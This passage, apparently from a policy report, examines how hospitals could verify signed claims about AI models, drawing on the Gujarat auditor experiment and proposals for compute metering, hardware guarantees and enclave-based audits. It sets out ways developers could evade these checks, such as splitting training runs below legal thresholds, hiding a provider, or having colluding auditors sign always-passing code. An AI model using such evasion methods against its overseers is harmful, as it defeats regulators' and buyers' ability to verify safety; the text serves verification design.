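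Extra signatures also have a cost, since issuers sometimes refuse to sign true statements. If each withholds a true claim with probability 0.1, all three sign it with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, so a rule that requires all three rejects 27.1% of true claims. A rule that requires any two of the three is more forgiving:

| Rule | False claims accepted, independent errors | False claims accepted, shared interest in 5% of cases | True claims rejected |
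|---|---|---|---|
| One issuer signs | 10% | 14.5% | 10% |
| Any two of three sign | 2.8% | 7.7% | 2.8% |
| All three sign | 0.1% | 5.1% | 27.1% |

When issuers make errors independently, requiring all three signatures instead of two reduces false acceptances by a factor of 28. When issuers share an interest in a false claim, it reduces them only from 7.7% to 5.1%, and the hospital still loses more than a quarter of the true claims.

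These probabilities are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for AI claims. But in one industry, researchers have measured how often auditors with conflicts of interest report falsely, and what happened when their incentives were changed.

### The auditors of Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required independent environmental audits of its more polluting factories since 1996. An auditor visits each factory three times a year, measures its air and water pollution, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. Until 2015, each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

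The system's rules required audit teams to get a new certificate every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

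The researchers worked with the regulator on an experiment with 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. In 2009 and 2010, 240 of the plants kept the usual system. The other 233, chosen at random, had a new one with four parts:

1. **Assignment.** The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. **Payment.** The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever it reported.
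3. **Back-checks.** Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings at the same spots, typically about ten days later and without warning. The auditors knew this could happen.
4. **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average was still 45,000.

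Near the end of the second year, the researchers also made secret back-checks at plants under the usual system. For particles in chimney smoke, auditors reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, and 73% as just below it (75% to 100% of the limit). The back-checks found 59% of the plants above the limit and only 19% just below it.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the usual system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%, but auditors still placed 39% of smoke readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

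The same audit firms reported differently depending on who had hired them, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Nine firms worked under both systems in the first year, and 15 did in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings under the two systems and found them 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new one.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mainly because of changes at the dirtiest plants. Part of this difference comes from a few control plants with extremely high readings, and it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the researchers cap those readings. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for the worst offenders, so a plant slightly over the limit had less reason to clean up.

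Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when pay linked to accuracy began, which is some evidence that this part worked. But this is a comparison over time, and something else could have changed at the same moment. The researchers also argue that the parts need each other. Without back-checks, a plant could bribe the auditor assigned to it. Without random assignment, an auditor would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. If the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring, even an assigned auditor might invent its figures.

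According to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by 3ie, which supported the study, the regulator's leadership approved the reforms in 2012. The regulator also needed a court's permission, and it introduced random assignment and fixed fees in January 2015. By 2019 it still had no on-site rechecks by outside experts, and its officials were reading through the audit reports themselves. Gujarat had therefore adopted a system that the experiment never tested, so the 80% reduction is not a reliable forecast of how that system would perform.

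India has since issued national rules on environmental audits, which include random allocation of auditors (Govindarajan, *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*). Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* connects this to the Gujarat experiment, but argues that independence also needs pooled payment, rotation of auditors and strong penalties. It notes that almost one in five posts at the national pollution board were vacant in May 2025. Rechecking takes staff, which may be why governments find it easier to adopt the other parts.

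### Signatures from opposed sides

For the five issuers in the example, one remedy is to require a signature from somebody who would lose if a false claim succeeded. Suppose such an issuer replaces one of the three in the calculation above. In the 5% of cases where the shared interest operates, the other two sign together, but the opposed issuer signs only by mistake, 10% of the time. All three then sign a false claim with probability

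0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.006

instead of 0.051. One opposed signer therefore does more than any number of additional friendly ones.

However, an opponent can also refuse to sign a true claim. If it withholds its signature from 30% of true claims, a rule that requires all three signatures rejects 43.3% of true claims. Provider B could delay the developer's launch just by asking more questions. The rules could require Provider B to give reasons for a refusal within two weeks and have an arbitrator settle disputes, but somebody would have to pay the arbitrator and show it the evidence.

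An opponent also has to be able to see the facts. Provider B knows nothing about Provider A's machines, and Provider A won't want to open its logs to a competitor. Rivals can also share an interest in a false claim. If two developers both want to stay below a legal limit, each could sign the other's falsely low figure.

Setting a separate threshold for each interest group gives single opponents less power. Suppose the hospital recognises three issuers on the developer's side and two opposed to it, with the same probabilities as before. If it accepts any three of the five signatures, the developer's side can satisfy the rule alone, and 5.8% of false claims pass. If it requires two signatures from the developer's side and one from the opposed side, 1.5% pass. Neither opponent can block a claim alone, but this rule rejects 11.5% of true claims, compared with 3.7% under the three-of-five rule.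 A single total weight, as in the scheme for weighted issuers discussed earlier, can't express this requirement.

This rule depends on whoever sorts the issuers into groups. The developer could set up or quietly fund a supposed critic, and Provider B would change groups if it signed a contract to host the finished model. The groups also have to differ by claim, since Provider B might want the compute figure to be high and still want the regulator to allow deployment. The hospital would need to keep a register of financial interests and update it often.

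### Assigned auditors and pooled fees

The Gujarat reforms would apply most directly to the auditor in the example. If the registry or the regulator drew the auditor's name from a list and paid it from a common fund, the developer couldn't shop for a lenient one. A flat fee for each audit is not enough if the developer still chooses whom to hire. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor paid this way may still believe that future work depends on the result.

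They also list other possible sources of money, including insurers, a regulator-run fund, an industry levy and large customers in high-stakes sectors. They think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention because both have reasons to want accurate results. They don't recommend a particular model because there is little evidence about which would work, but they want progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

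Random assignment needs a large enough pool of auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, and their work was fairly standard. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on safety evaluation at specialised AI organisations and government institutes. A random draw could easily pick a team that lacks the right expertise or has recently worked for the developer. Limiting the draw to qualified auditors without a conflict of interest might leave only two, and the developer could cultivate good relations with both.

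Somebody also needs the power to impose the draw. The plants in Gujarat had to accept their auditors because a court had created the system and the regulator could close the plants down. The registry has no such power over the developer. A large group of hospitals could refuse to buy from developers that choose their own auditors, but a developer with enough other customers could ignore the refusal.

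### Spot checks

An issuer that makes many similar claims has good reason to fear random checks. If each report has a 20% chance of being checked, an auditor that files ten false reports has only an 11% chance of avoiding a check on all of them (0.8^10). But an auditor that signs one important false report a year has an 80% chance of avoiding a check that year. A registry with few but important claims should therefore check a much larger share of them, perhaps all, which brings back the work it saved by leaving claims unchecked.

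The check must also be able to show whether the claim is true. Engineers could return to a factory in Gujarat and take another sample, although pollution varies from day to day and one different result didn't prove fraud. A second auditor can repeat a safety test if it still has access to the same model. When a claim is about a past event, the checker can only inspect records, which may come from the issuer that signed the claim. A checker that depends on the developer for work also has the same conflict of interest as the auditor. The colleges in the experiment avoided this conflict because they held a different class of certificate and would never audit those plants.

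### Deposits and liability

A deposit gives an issuer something to lose. Each issuer pays money to a neutral party before signing and forfeits it if somebody proves the claim false. If the issuer gains G from the false claim and keeps that gain even when caught, lying doesn't pay when

p × D > G

where p is the chance of proof and D is the deposit. If a false claim earns the issuer $1 million and the chance of proof is 5%, the deposit must exceed $20 million. With a 20% chance of proof, it must exceed $5 million. Better checks therefore make smaller deposits possible.

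Few auditors could afford such sums, and those that could might be large firms with many other contracts from the same developers. A deposit also doesn't stop an issuer from withholding a claim, and it encourages vague wording that nobody can prove false. The neutral party also needs a clear standard of proof. Honest auditors make mistakes, and if a mistake costs $5 million, careful ones may decline to sign. It may be easier to demand deposits from the party with the most to gain. In the year before the Gujarat experiment, the regulator made about 3% of the plants post a bank guarantee against future violations, putting the plants' own money at risk.

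Liability works in a similar way but doesn't tie up money in advance. If the auditor's report is false and the hospital loses money as a result, it can sue, and the signature is good evidence of what the auditor said. Liability can also cover statements that are true but misleading, since a court can consider what a reasonable reader would have understood. The main objection is that compensation comes late and only to those who can afford to sue. The hospital has to prove the falsehood, its own loss and the link between them, and by then a small auditor may be bankrupt. Auditors may also disclaim liability in their terms, as TRUSTe did when it prohibited users from relying on its certifications.

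Putting a person's name on the claim may help at much lower cost. Brundage and colleagues cite research in which financial auditing results improved when lead auditors had to sign their findings. An organisation can use its key to sign thousands of claims without anyone feeling responsible for a particular one, so the credential could also require the signature of the person who led the audit.

### Making omissions visible

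These remedies apply to claims that somebody has asked an issuer to make and that the hospital can see. Dealing with omitted claims requires a different approach, in which the hospital knows beforehand what it should receive.

The first part is a fixed list of required claims. The hospital could demand a compute report from every provider the developer has used, an audit result for each of three named tests, and the regulator's decision. If any of these were missing, the hospital would treat the credential as incomplete, whatever the reason. Similarly, financial auditors are already expected to draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and Brundage and colleagues recommend the same rule for AI. But a list can't reveal a provider that nobody has mentioned. It also encourages developers to do well on the listed tests and neglect everything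 else.

The second part is to register every audit before it begins. The auditor sends the registry a signed entry with its name, the model's hash, the test, the pass mark and the expected finish date. The registry returns a timestamped receipt. The hospital accepts a result only if it matches an earlier entry, and it asks for the outcome of every other entry about the same model. If the developer hires five auditors and shows one pass, the hospital sees the other four entries. This would also prevent an auditor from choosing the pass mark after seeing the score, which is the main reason Brundage and colleagues recommend registering evaluation plans in advance.

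Registration would change current practice considerably. Brundage and colleagues report that developers and evaluators usually work under individually negotiated, confidential contracts, and that outsiders sometimes don't learn who the evaluator was. A developer may object that an entry would reveal an unreleased model to its competitors. The registry could publish only the number of entries for each developer until the model's release, but the hospital would then have to trust the registry to disclose every entry later.

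The developer could also pay an auditor for informal "advice" on whether the model would pass, and register an audit only if it would. To prevent this, auditors would have to register informal tests as well, which a colluding auditor wouldn't do. After a failed audit, the developer could change the model slightly so that it has a new hash and an apparently clean record. Lineage claims would connect the two versions, if the developer supplied them.

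An entry can be unfinished for harmless reasons, such as the auditor running out of staff or the developer cancelling the model. Audits are also supposed to find failures that are then repaired and retested, and a hospital that rejected every model with a failure on its record would give developers a strong reason to avoid difficult tests. So the hospital still has to read and judge the explanations, but it knows which results to ask about.

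## Can training compute be attested this way?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It seems well suited to multi-party attestation, because each cloud provider has evidence about its own share and anyone can add the shares up. However, a developer usually wants to show that its total is below a legal limit, and anyone checking this claim needs evidence about every computer the developer used.

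### Which operations count

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that this threshold is fixed, although the compute behind leading models has doubled about every six months. Some researchers want to raise it to 10^26. Article 51(3) allows this, but the threshold was still 10^25 when Ansari wrote in April 2026.

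California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Their developers must publish information about them and report serious safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties.

Both laws count more than the main training run. The EU Act counts cumulative compute, and its recitals include fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training examples written by a model). California counts the original run and the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but its definition doesn't mention synthetic data. If a developer uses 9.5 × 10^25 operations for training and 10^25 for generating data, its total is 1.05 × 10^26 under the EU Act and may be only 9.5 × 10^25 under California's law. Each claim therefore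 has to state which kinds of work it includes. A provider may not know this, since it often can't see what customers run on the machines it rents out.

Distillation raises the same problem. Ansari describes a developer that trains a large "teacher" model above the threshold, never releases it, and uses its answers to train a smaller model below the threshold. A claim covering only the smaller model's training run would be true but would omit most of the compute used to produce it.

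According to Ansari, regulation in the EU, the US and the UK has so far relied on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical way to check them. Signed claims from cloud providers would therefore be an improvement, even with the weaknesses described below.

### Two true claims that hide a crossing

Suppose the developer in the example trains a larger successor to its model. Provider A performs 6 × 10^25 operations and Provider B performs 5 × 10^25, so the total is 1.1 × 10^26, which is above California's threshold of 10^26. To keep the exact figures confidential, the credential shows only that each provider has signed "below 10^26 operations". Both claims are true and both signatures are valid, but the hospital can't see that the total is above the threshold. If n providers each sign such a claim, the total can be almost n times the threshold.

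One remedy is to give each provider a share of the limit. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest something similar for treaties in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They would halve the limit for each part of the check, because two small violations in different places could add up to a large one. If each provider's limit were 5 × 10^25 operations, Provider A could not sign. But the same rule would reject a lawful model that took 6 × 10^25 operations at one provider and 10^25 at the other. Unequal shares, such as 8 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^25, would solve this, although they would reveal roughly how the developer divided the work.

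A proof over the sum is more precise. Like Coconut, it uses commitments to hidden numbers:

1. Provider A picks a random number r and computes C_A = g^a × h^r, where a is its operation count. The points g and h are public, and nobody knows the exponent that turns one into the other. Provider A signs C_A together with the hash of the model and tells the developer r.
2. Provider B does the same with its own count b and a random number s, which gives C_B = g^b × h^s.
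3. Anyone can multiply the two commitments. The result, g^(a + b) × h^(r + s), is a commitment to the total.
4. The developer knows both a + b and r + s, so it can prove in zero knowledge that the hidden total is below 10^26.

In the example, the developer can't complete the last step because the total is too high. Each provider also has to prove that its own figure isn't negative. Otherwise, a colluding Provider A could commit to minus 2 × 10^25 and cancel part of Provider B's honest figure.

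However, the proof does not detect a false figure. If Provider A signs 4 × 10^25 instead of 6 × 10^25, the total falls to 9 × 10^25 and the proof succeeds.

### Two meters on the same chips

Now suppose that Provider B rents some of its machines from Provider A and lets the developer use them. Both providers' meters recorded the 3 × 10^25 operations that ran on these machines. The signed figures still add up to 1.1 × 10^26, but the true total is 8 × 10^25. The developer is below the threshold but can't prove it.

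The opposite error is worse for the hospital. If each provider assumes that the other will report the shared machines, Provider A signs 3 × 10^25 and Provider B signs 2 × 10^25. The signed total is then 5 × 10^25, which omits the 3 × 10^25 operations on the shared machines.

To prevent both errors, each claim can refer to a list of the chips and hours it covers, and the registry can reject any set of claims that lists the same chip twice for the same hour. If the providers don't want to disclose their lists, they can replace each entry with a hash computed using a secret that only they share. Equal entries will still match, but outsiders can't guess them. The comparison doesn't detect omissions, so someone also has to check that the lists include the shared machines.

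A single meter can also count the same work twice. Baker and colleagues distinguish the operations that training a model requires from those the chips perform. Chips often recalculate an intermediate result because fetching it from memory would take longer. As a rule of thumb, running the model on its training data takes a third of the required operations, and working out how to adjust the weights takes the other two thirds. If the chips repeat the whole first part, they perform a third more operations than required. A model that requires 8 × 10^25 operations would then show about 1.07 × 10^26 on the chips' counters. The developer could report the first figure and its provider the second. Both figures would be correct, but only the provider's is above 10^26. The claims have to use the same counting method before anybody adds them up.

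### The provider nobody named

Suppose again that the true total is 1.1 × 10^26 operations, but the developer has moved 2 × 10^25 of them from Provider B to a third company, Provider C, without disclosing it. Provider A signs 6 × 10^25 and Provider B signs 3 × 10^25. Both are honest and nothing overlaps, so the developer can prove that the sum is below 10^26, and better meters at Providers A and B would not reveal the missing operations.

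Ansari compares such splitting to the way money launderers divide payments to stay below reporting limits. He cites a calculation for BLOOM, an openly released language model whose training took 5.8 × 10^23 operations. In theory, the work could have appeared as 58 separate runs of 10^22 operations each. This is hard to detect unless providers share information about their customers.

Hashes of the model's files can reveal some of the missing work. Each provider can sign the hashes of the files it started from and ended with. If Provider C did the middle part of the training, Provider B's first file won't match Provider A's last one. If Provider C did the final part, the model on sale won't match Provider B's last file. If Provider C did the first part, Provider A would have started from a partly trained model. To rule this out, the chain has to begin with verifiably random weights, a check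 that Baker and colleagues also list. But if Provider C trained a teacher model or generated synthetic data, the chain of files would have no gap.

The hospital should therefore treat the signed total as a minimum. One honest provider can be enough to show that a model is above a limit. Provider A's 6 × 10^25 operations alone put this model above the EU threshold. Showing that a model is below a limit takes an honest claim from every provider and a reason to believe that there are no others.

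### Who controls the meter?

Training compute figures can come from several kinds of evidence. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The ratings are one author's reading of published research, so they may not reflect any progress companies have made in private.

| Source of the figure | Who controls the meter | What that party could gain from a wrong figure | Maturity in April 2026 |
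|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | The provider | A satisfied customer, or extra duties for a rival | Currently deployable |
| Workload certificates from chips | The chip maker, through its software and keys, and the chips' owner | More sales for the chip maker; a satisfied customer or lighter duties for the owner | Requires research and development |
| Guarantee processors (FlexHEG) | Whoever approves the processor's software | Lighter duties for an owner, or an advantage over rivals for a state | Requires research and development |
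| Training transcripts | The developer, with a log kept by the chips | Lighter duties, or cover for a secret run | Requires research and development |

When the developer trains in its own data centre, it also controls the first meter, and the provider's signature adds no second opinion.

### Cloud billing records

Providers already record which chips a customer used and for how long, because they charge for them. They can estimate the operations as follows:

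operations = chips × seconds × top speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that the customer's program achieves. Suppose the developer rents 20,000 chips for 90 days, each with a top speed of 10^15 operations per second. The total is about 4.7 × 10^25 operations at 30% utilisation and 9.3 × 10^25 at 60%, but the bill is the same. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation can vary from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work and the hardware.

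The hours are more reliable than the estimate, because a provider that records too few loses income and a developer that is charged for too many will complain. The provider could therefore sign the hours and a maximum number of operations, calculated as if the hardware ran at full speed throughout. Here the maximum is 1.6 × 10^26, which is too high to show whether the model is below California's threshold of 10^26. For a run a quarter of this size, the maximum would be 3.9 × 10^25, and the provider could sign "below 10^26" for the computing it supplied without knowing the utilisation.

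### Workload certificates from chips

A workload certificate is a statement, signed by the chips, of how they produced a particular model. Baker and colleagues outline how this could work. The chips start only with approved system software. When the developer loads a job, it has to declare whether the job is training and where the weights and data will be in memory. The system software checks the declaration against what the program does, then signs a certificate that ties the finished model to its code and data. If the certificate also records the operations, the hospital gets a figure for training compute that doesn't depend on the provider's estimate.

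The developer might delete an inconvenient certificate. To make this detectable, each chip can keep a secure count of the certificates it has issued. If the count is 500 and the developer hands over only 499, one is missing. This guards against omissions better than a bundle of claims does, but only for chips that someone knows about.

A limited version of such certificates already exists as open-source software. A full version is harder because a developer could disguise model weights as other data. Ansari adds that the security features of current AI chips don't yet cover jobs spread over several chips, and large training runs use thousands. This claim may be out of date, since it comes from an April 2025 report that also mentioned Nvidia's plans to support such jobs in its next generation of chips.

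### Guarantee processors

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose a design called FlexHEG, which adds a second processor to monitor each AI chip or small group of chips. All data to and from the AI chip would pass through this "guarantee processor", and the two would share a sealed enclosure. If anybody tampered with the enclosure, the device would erase the secret key it uses to sign claims.

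The guarantee processors could identify one another and combine their counts into a statement such as "this model was trained with less than *X* total FLOP" (floating-point operations), without revealing the exact number. This would prevent the hidden crossing in the earlier example, and the processors could also avoid counting any chip's work twice. The total would still exclude work done on any chip without a guarantee processor.

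Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open source so that rival states can inspect it. They leave open who should set its rules, mentioning possibilities from the chip's owner to a group of states. How much the hospital can rely on the count depends on who sets them. If the developer owns the chips and can change the counting program, the guarantee processor's signature adds little assurance beyond the developer's own. If several parties with opposed interests must approve every change, no single party can lower the count unnoticed. The guarantee processor could also block unapproved runs from starting, but a claim about compute needs only the count.

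Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that chip makers would need one to four years to add the feature to all leading designs. Older chips would remain useful for the most advanced models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, so the full transition would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the time manufacturers started work. Petrie and Aarne wanted the system to be ready by 2027, so they also consider adding it to existing machines, for example by replacing their network cards. Ansari reported in April 2026 that nobody had yet manufactured the design.

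### Training transcripts and sampled chips

A training transcript is the developer's record of a run, including the code, the data and copies of the weights saved along the way. An inspector can compare it with evidence from the chips. In a proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit, which Ansari describes, the check works roughly as follows:

1. During training, software on the chips occasionally hashes the weights in memory and logs the result.
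2. The inspector picks some chips at random and looks for their logged hashes in the transcripts. A hash that fits no transcript suggests an undeclared run.
3. The inspector repeats randomly chosen parts of the training, from one saved copy of the weights to the next, and checks that the results are close. This takes place on computers that both sides trust.

Inspecting a random sample of chips works well for detecting large secret training runs. If 10% of the chips took part in one and the inspector examines 30 chips, the chance of picking at least one that took part is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. If only 1% took part, the chance is about 26%. The sample includes only declared chips, so this method can't detect a run that used only undeclared ones.

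Repeating the training is not fully conclusive. As with fine-tuning, two honest runs may not match exactly, so the inspector has to accept small differences, which a dishonest developer could exploit. Baker and colleagues also discuss transcripts that combine pieces from different runs or contain code that loads finished weights instead of calculating them. They list many possible countermeasures but say it is unclear which would be enough.

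### Secret work on known machines

In the examples so far, the developer gains by reporting too little compute. It could also gain by reporting too much for a harmless project, because this would explain why its chips were busy while they trained something else. For example, it could run a simulation once and claim to have run it twice.

Baker and colleagues propose to compare the time that chips were active with the time that the declared work should have taken. In the billing example, 20,000 chips ran for 90 days, which is 43.2 million chip-hours. If the developer declares a run of 3.1 × 10^25 operations, that run would take about 17 million chip-hours at 50% utilisation, leaving 26 million unexplained. But if the developer's software reached only 20% utilisation, the same run would take all 43 million. Assuming a lower utilisation would make an inspector less likely to suspect honest developers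 but more likely to miss secret runs.

Power meters could provide a second measurement, since busy chips use more electricity. However, the relationship between power and operations is complicated, and Baker and colleagues expect such methods to miss relatively small amounts of undeclared work. Their proposals are for activities that use thousands of chips for several months. A modest error could matter for the hospital if the declared total is 9.5 × 10^25 operations.

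### Undeclared machines and chips in the wrong hands

To find undeclared data centres, Baker and colleagues suggest tracking chips from the factory until they are destroyed, with random inspections. Many chips are already in use, so inspectors would have to find them first. Satellite images could help, but a data centre can be underground or look like another kind of building.

A 2025 working paper from the research organisation RAND, which had not yet formally reviewed it, groups the possible verification methods into six layers: security features in the chips, devices that record network traffic, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The first three depend on equipment in buildings that the party being checked usually controls. Someone with physical possession of a chip may be able to extract its signing key or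 falsify its reports. The paper concludes that all three technical layers can probably be circumvented until research and infrastructure advance substantially.

Replacing insecure chips would be expensive. Baker and colleagues estimate that four million Nvidia H100 chips, roughly the number of data-centre chips the company shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion.

Ansari is more optimistic about how much protection would be enough. He argues that protection against companies only has to make cheating more expensive than compliance, while protection against states has to ensure that tampering leaves evidence inspectors can find later. He expects the hardware needed for treaties to take six to eight years or more, but considers existing tools, such as provider records and customer identity checks, sufficient for domestic reporting rules.

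The difference comes partly from the opponents they consider. Baker and colleagues mainly consider a state that may have the chip designer and the cloud provider on its side. The developer in the example is a company that rents machines from two others, and Provider B has reasons not to help it cheat. Provider records could therefore be good evidence of the work done at each named provider. But Ansari also notes that these records cover only each provider's own business and not developers' own machines, so they are much weaker evidence that total training compute is below a limit.

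People may be better than chips at revealing a missing provider. Baker and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-4 paper credits 287 contributors and Google DeepMind's Gemini paper credits 1,254, without counting many of the people who build and maintain data centres. Whistleblower programmes need no new hardware, though a small and loyal team might still keep a secret. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees confidentially check what their employer has declared. In the example, the registry could publish the list of providers behind each total, so that Provider C's engineers could see that their company was missing.

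## Can audit results be attested this way?

To attest a compute total, somebody has to know about every computer the developer used. An audit covers much less, typically one model and one test. If the test runs on a computer, the computer's hardware can sign a record of it, so the hospital doesn't have to rely entirely on the auditor's word. But the hardware can attest only some parts of the result.

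### Four parts of an audit result

The auditor in the example claims that the model passed a named safety test. Suppose the test consists of 500 messages designed to provoke harmful answers, and a model passes if at most 3% of its answers are harmful. The full claim might be "The model with hash w, given test set d, produced 12 harmful answers out of 500 (2.4%), so it passes."

| Part of the claim | What a machine can attest | What somebody has to judge |
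|---|---|---|
| Model: hash w | The test program loaded the file with this hash | Whether that file behaves like the product on sale |
| Test: set d | The program used these messages and this scoring code | Whether they are the right messages for the purpose |
| Score: 2.4% | The scoring code counted 12 harmful answers | Whether the code recognises harm |
| Conclusion: pass | 2.4% is below 3% | Whether 3% is low enough for a hospital |

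Scoring a multiple-choice exam is simple. When a test checks for harmful answers, the scoring code often uses a second AI model as the judge. A machine can attest that the second model labelled, for example, 12 answers as harmful, but some of those labels may be wrong.

### How Attestable Audits works

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a protocol for a developer and an auditor who don't trust each other. The developer doesn't want to hand over its weights. The auditor doesn't want to hand over its questions, because the developer could train the model to answer them. Both send their files to a trusted execution environment, or enclave, on a rented machine:

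1. **Agreement.** The auditor and the regulator agree on the questions and on the audit code, which puts the questions to the model and scores the answers.
2. **Start.** The enclave starts from a published software image and creates a new pair of keys. The hardware signs a report that contains a measurement of the image and the enclave's public key.
3. **Upload.** The developer checks the report and encrypts the model so that only this enclave can read it. The auditor does the same with the questions and the audit code.
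4. **Test.** The enclave runs the audit code on the model in a sandbox, a closed-off area that keeps both from interfering with the enclave's other software. The code returns one overall result.
5. **Publication.** The enclave hashes the model and the audit files. The hardware signs an attestation that links these hashes to the result, and the enclave publishes both in a transparency log and shuts down.

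| Party | What it supplies | Who else can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's weights | Nobody |
| Auditor | The questions and the audit code | The regulator |
| Cloud company | The machine | Does not apply |
| Hospital | Its own messages, once the model is in use | Nobody, unless the hospital discloses them |

This secrecy depends on the hardware working as its maker promises.

The published pseudocode differs from the description by passing only the two hashes to the signing function and publishing the result separately. Anyone who builds the system should include the result in what the hardware signs, because otherwise somebody could change the published result without invalidating the signature.

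The hospital also sees only a hash of the audit code. A colluding auditor could write code that always returns a pass, and the hardware would still sign the result. The hospital is relying on the regulator to have read the code, so it should ask for the regulator's signature on the hash.

### What the prototype could do

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and Llama-3.1-8B, an openly released language model with 8 billion weights. They used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, XSum is a summarization test, and ToxicChat is a set of real users' messages, some written to provoke toxic answers. The prototype had little memory and no graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs such models, so it used a copy of the model with 4-bit weights on an ordinary processor.

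| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave, 16-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Correct MMLU answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

A token is a piece of text averaging about four characters. At these prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much per token as the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues report a factor of 21.7, but that matches the ratio for the ordinary processor without an enclave.

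If all 500 ToxicChat answers reached the prototype's limit of 256 tokens, generating them in the enclave would still cost less than $8, but it would take about 19 hours, compared with 11 minutes on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version with secure GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary GPU use. Model size is a more serious limit. The researchers note that enclaves could not yet span several GPUs.

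To get around the memory limit, the protocol lets an enclave quantise the model and attest that the smaller copy came from the original. The developer can then have the copy audited and deploy the original. The signatures would be accurate, but the hospital would be buying a model that nobody had tested. In the prototype, the two versions gave similar shares of toxic answers, but their MMLU scores differed by 7.5 percentage points, partly because other settings also differed. The credential should therefore show both models' hashes and which version the auditor tested.

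Everyone also has to trust the hardware maker, in this case Amazon. The parties could repeat the audit on several makers' hardware and let each reader choose which attestation to believe. This would make a forged result less of a threat, but it would also put the weights and questions in more places, and one broken enclave would be enough to leak them.

### Property cards signed by hardware

Developers often publish a model card, a short document that lists a model's intended uses and test scores. Readers usually have to trust it. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) uses enclaves to make each entry checkable. A small program inside the enclave measures one property, such as accuracy on a test set, and the hardware signs the result together with hashes of the model and the data.

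Laminator also combines these hardware attestations with signed claims from outside organisations. Applied to the example, three parties could each sign a different statement:

- The hardware attests that program p measured 2.4% harmful answers for model w on test set d.
- A medical association states that test set d is suitable for hospital use.
- A software reviewer states that program p may attest this kind of score.

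The hospital matches the hashes and combines the three statements. This is multi-party attestation on a small scale, and it separates the automated part of the audit from the parts that need judgement. In the prototype, the third statement was a fixed list inside the checking software.

Measuring and signing added at most 0.35% to the time for an accuracy test. However, the largest model tested was an image classifier with 14.7 million parameters, and the baseline was the same work already running in an enclave. Duddu and colleagues point out that an attestation covers "the computations done, not their correctness", so if the measuring program has a bug, the hardware signs the wrong score.

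*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to language models, using an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 GPU that both support attestation. The largest model tested was also Llama-3.1-8B, but not reduced to 4 bits. Running MMLU on it took 7.9 minutes instead of 7.7 when the test set was in protected memory, and 8.8 instead of 7.8 when the program read questions from disk as needed.

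Reading from disk takes longer because somebody who controls the machine could change a question after the enclave has hashed the file. PAL\*M therefore hashes each question when the program reads it, together with its position i in the list, and multiplies the results modulo a large prime number:

hash of the test set = h(q₁, 1) × h(q₂, 2) × … × h(qₙ, n)

The product is the same in any order, so the program can draw the questions at random. If somebody replaces a question or swaps two of them, the product changes.

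PAL\*M can also attest that one model is a fine-tuned or quantised version of another, which would supply the lineage claims described earlier. Chantasantitam and colleagues assume that the model fits in one GPU's memory, and they exclude physical attacks on the hardware. That exclusion matters if the developer runs the audit in its own data centre.

### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof can replace the hardware's signature. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) uses a type that is short and quick to check. The developer publishes a hash of the weights. For each test question, it runs the model and proves that the weights with that hash produce the answer it reports. The hospital checks the proofs and marks the answers itself. The weights stay secret, although the proofs reveal the general type of model.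 If the developer wants to hide the answers too, it can add a proof that they were marked correctly.

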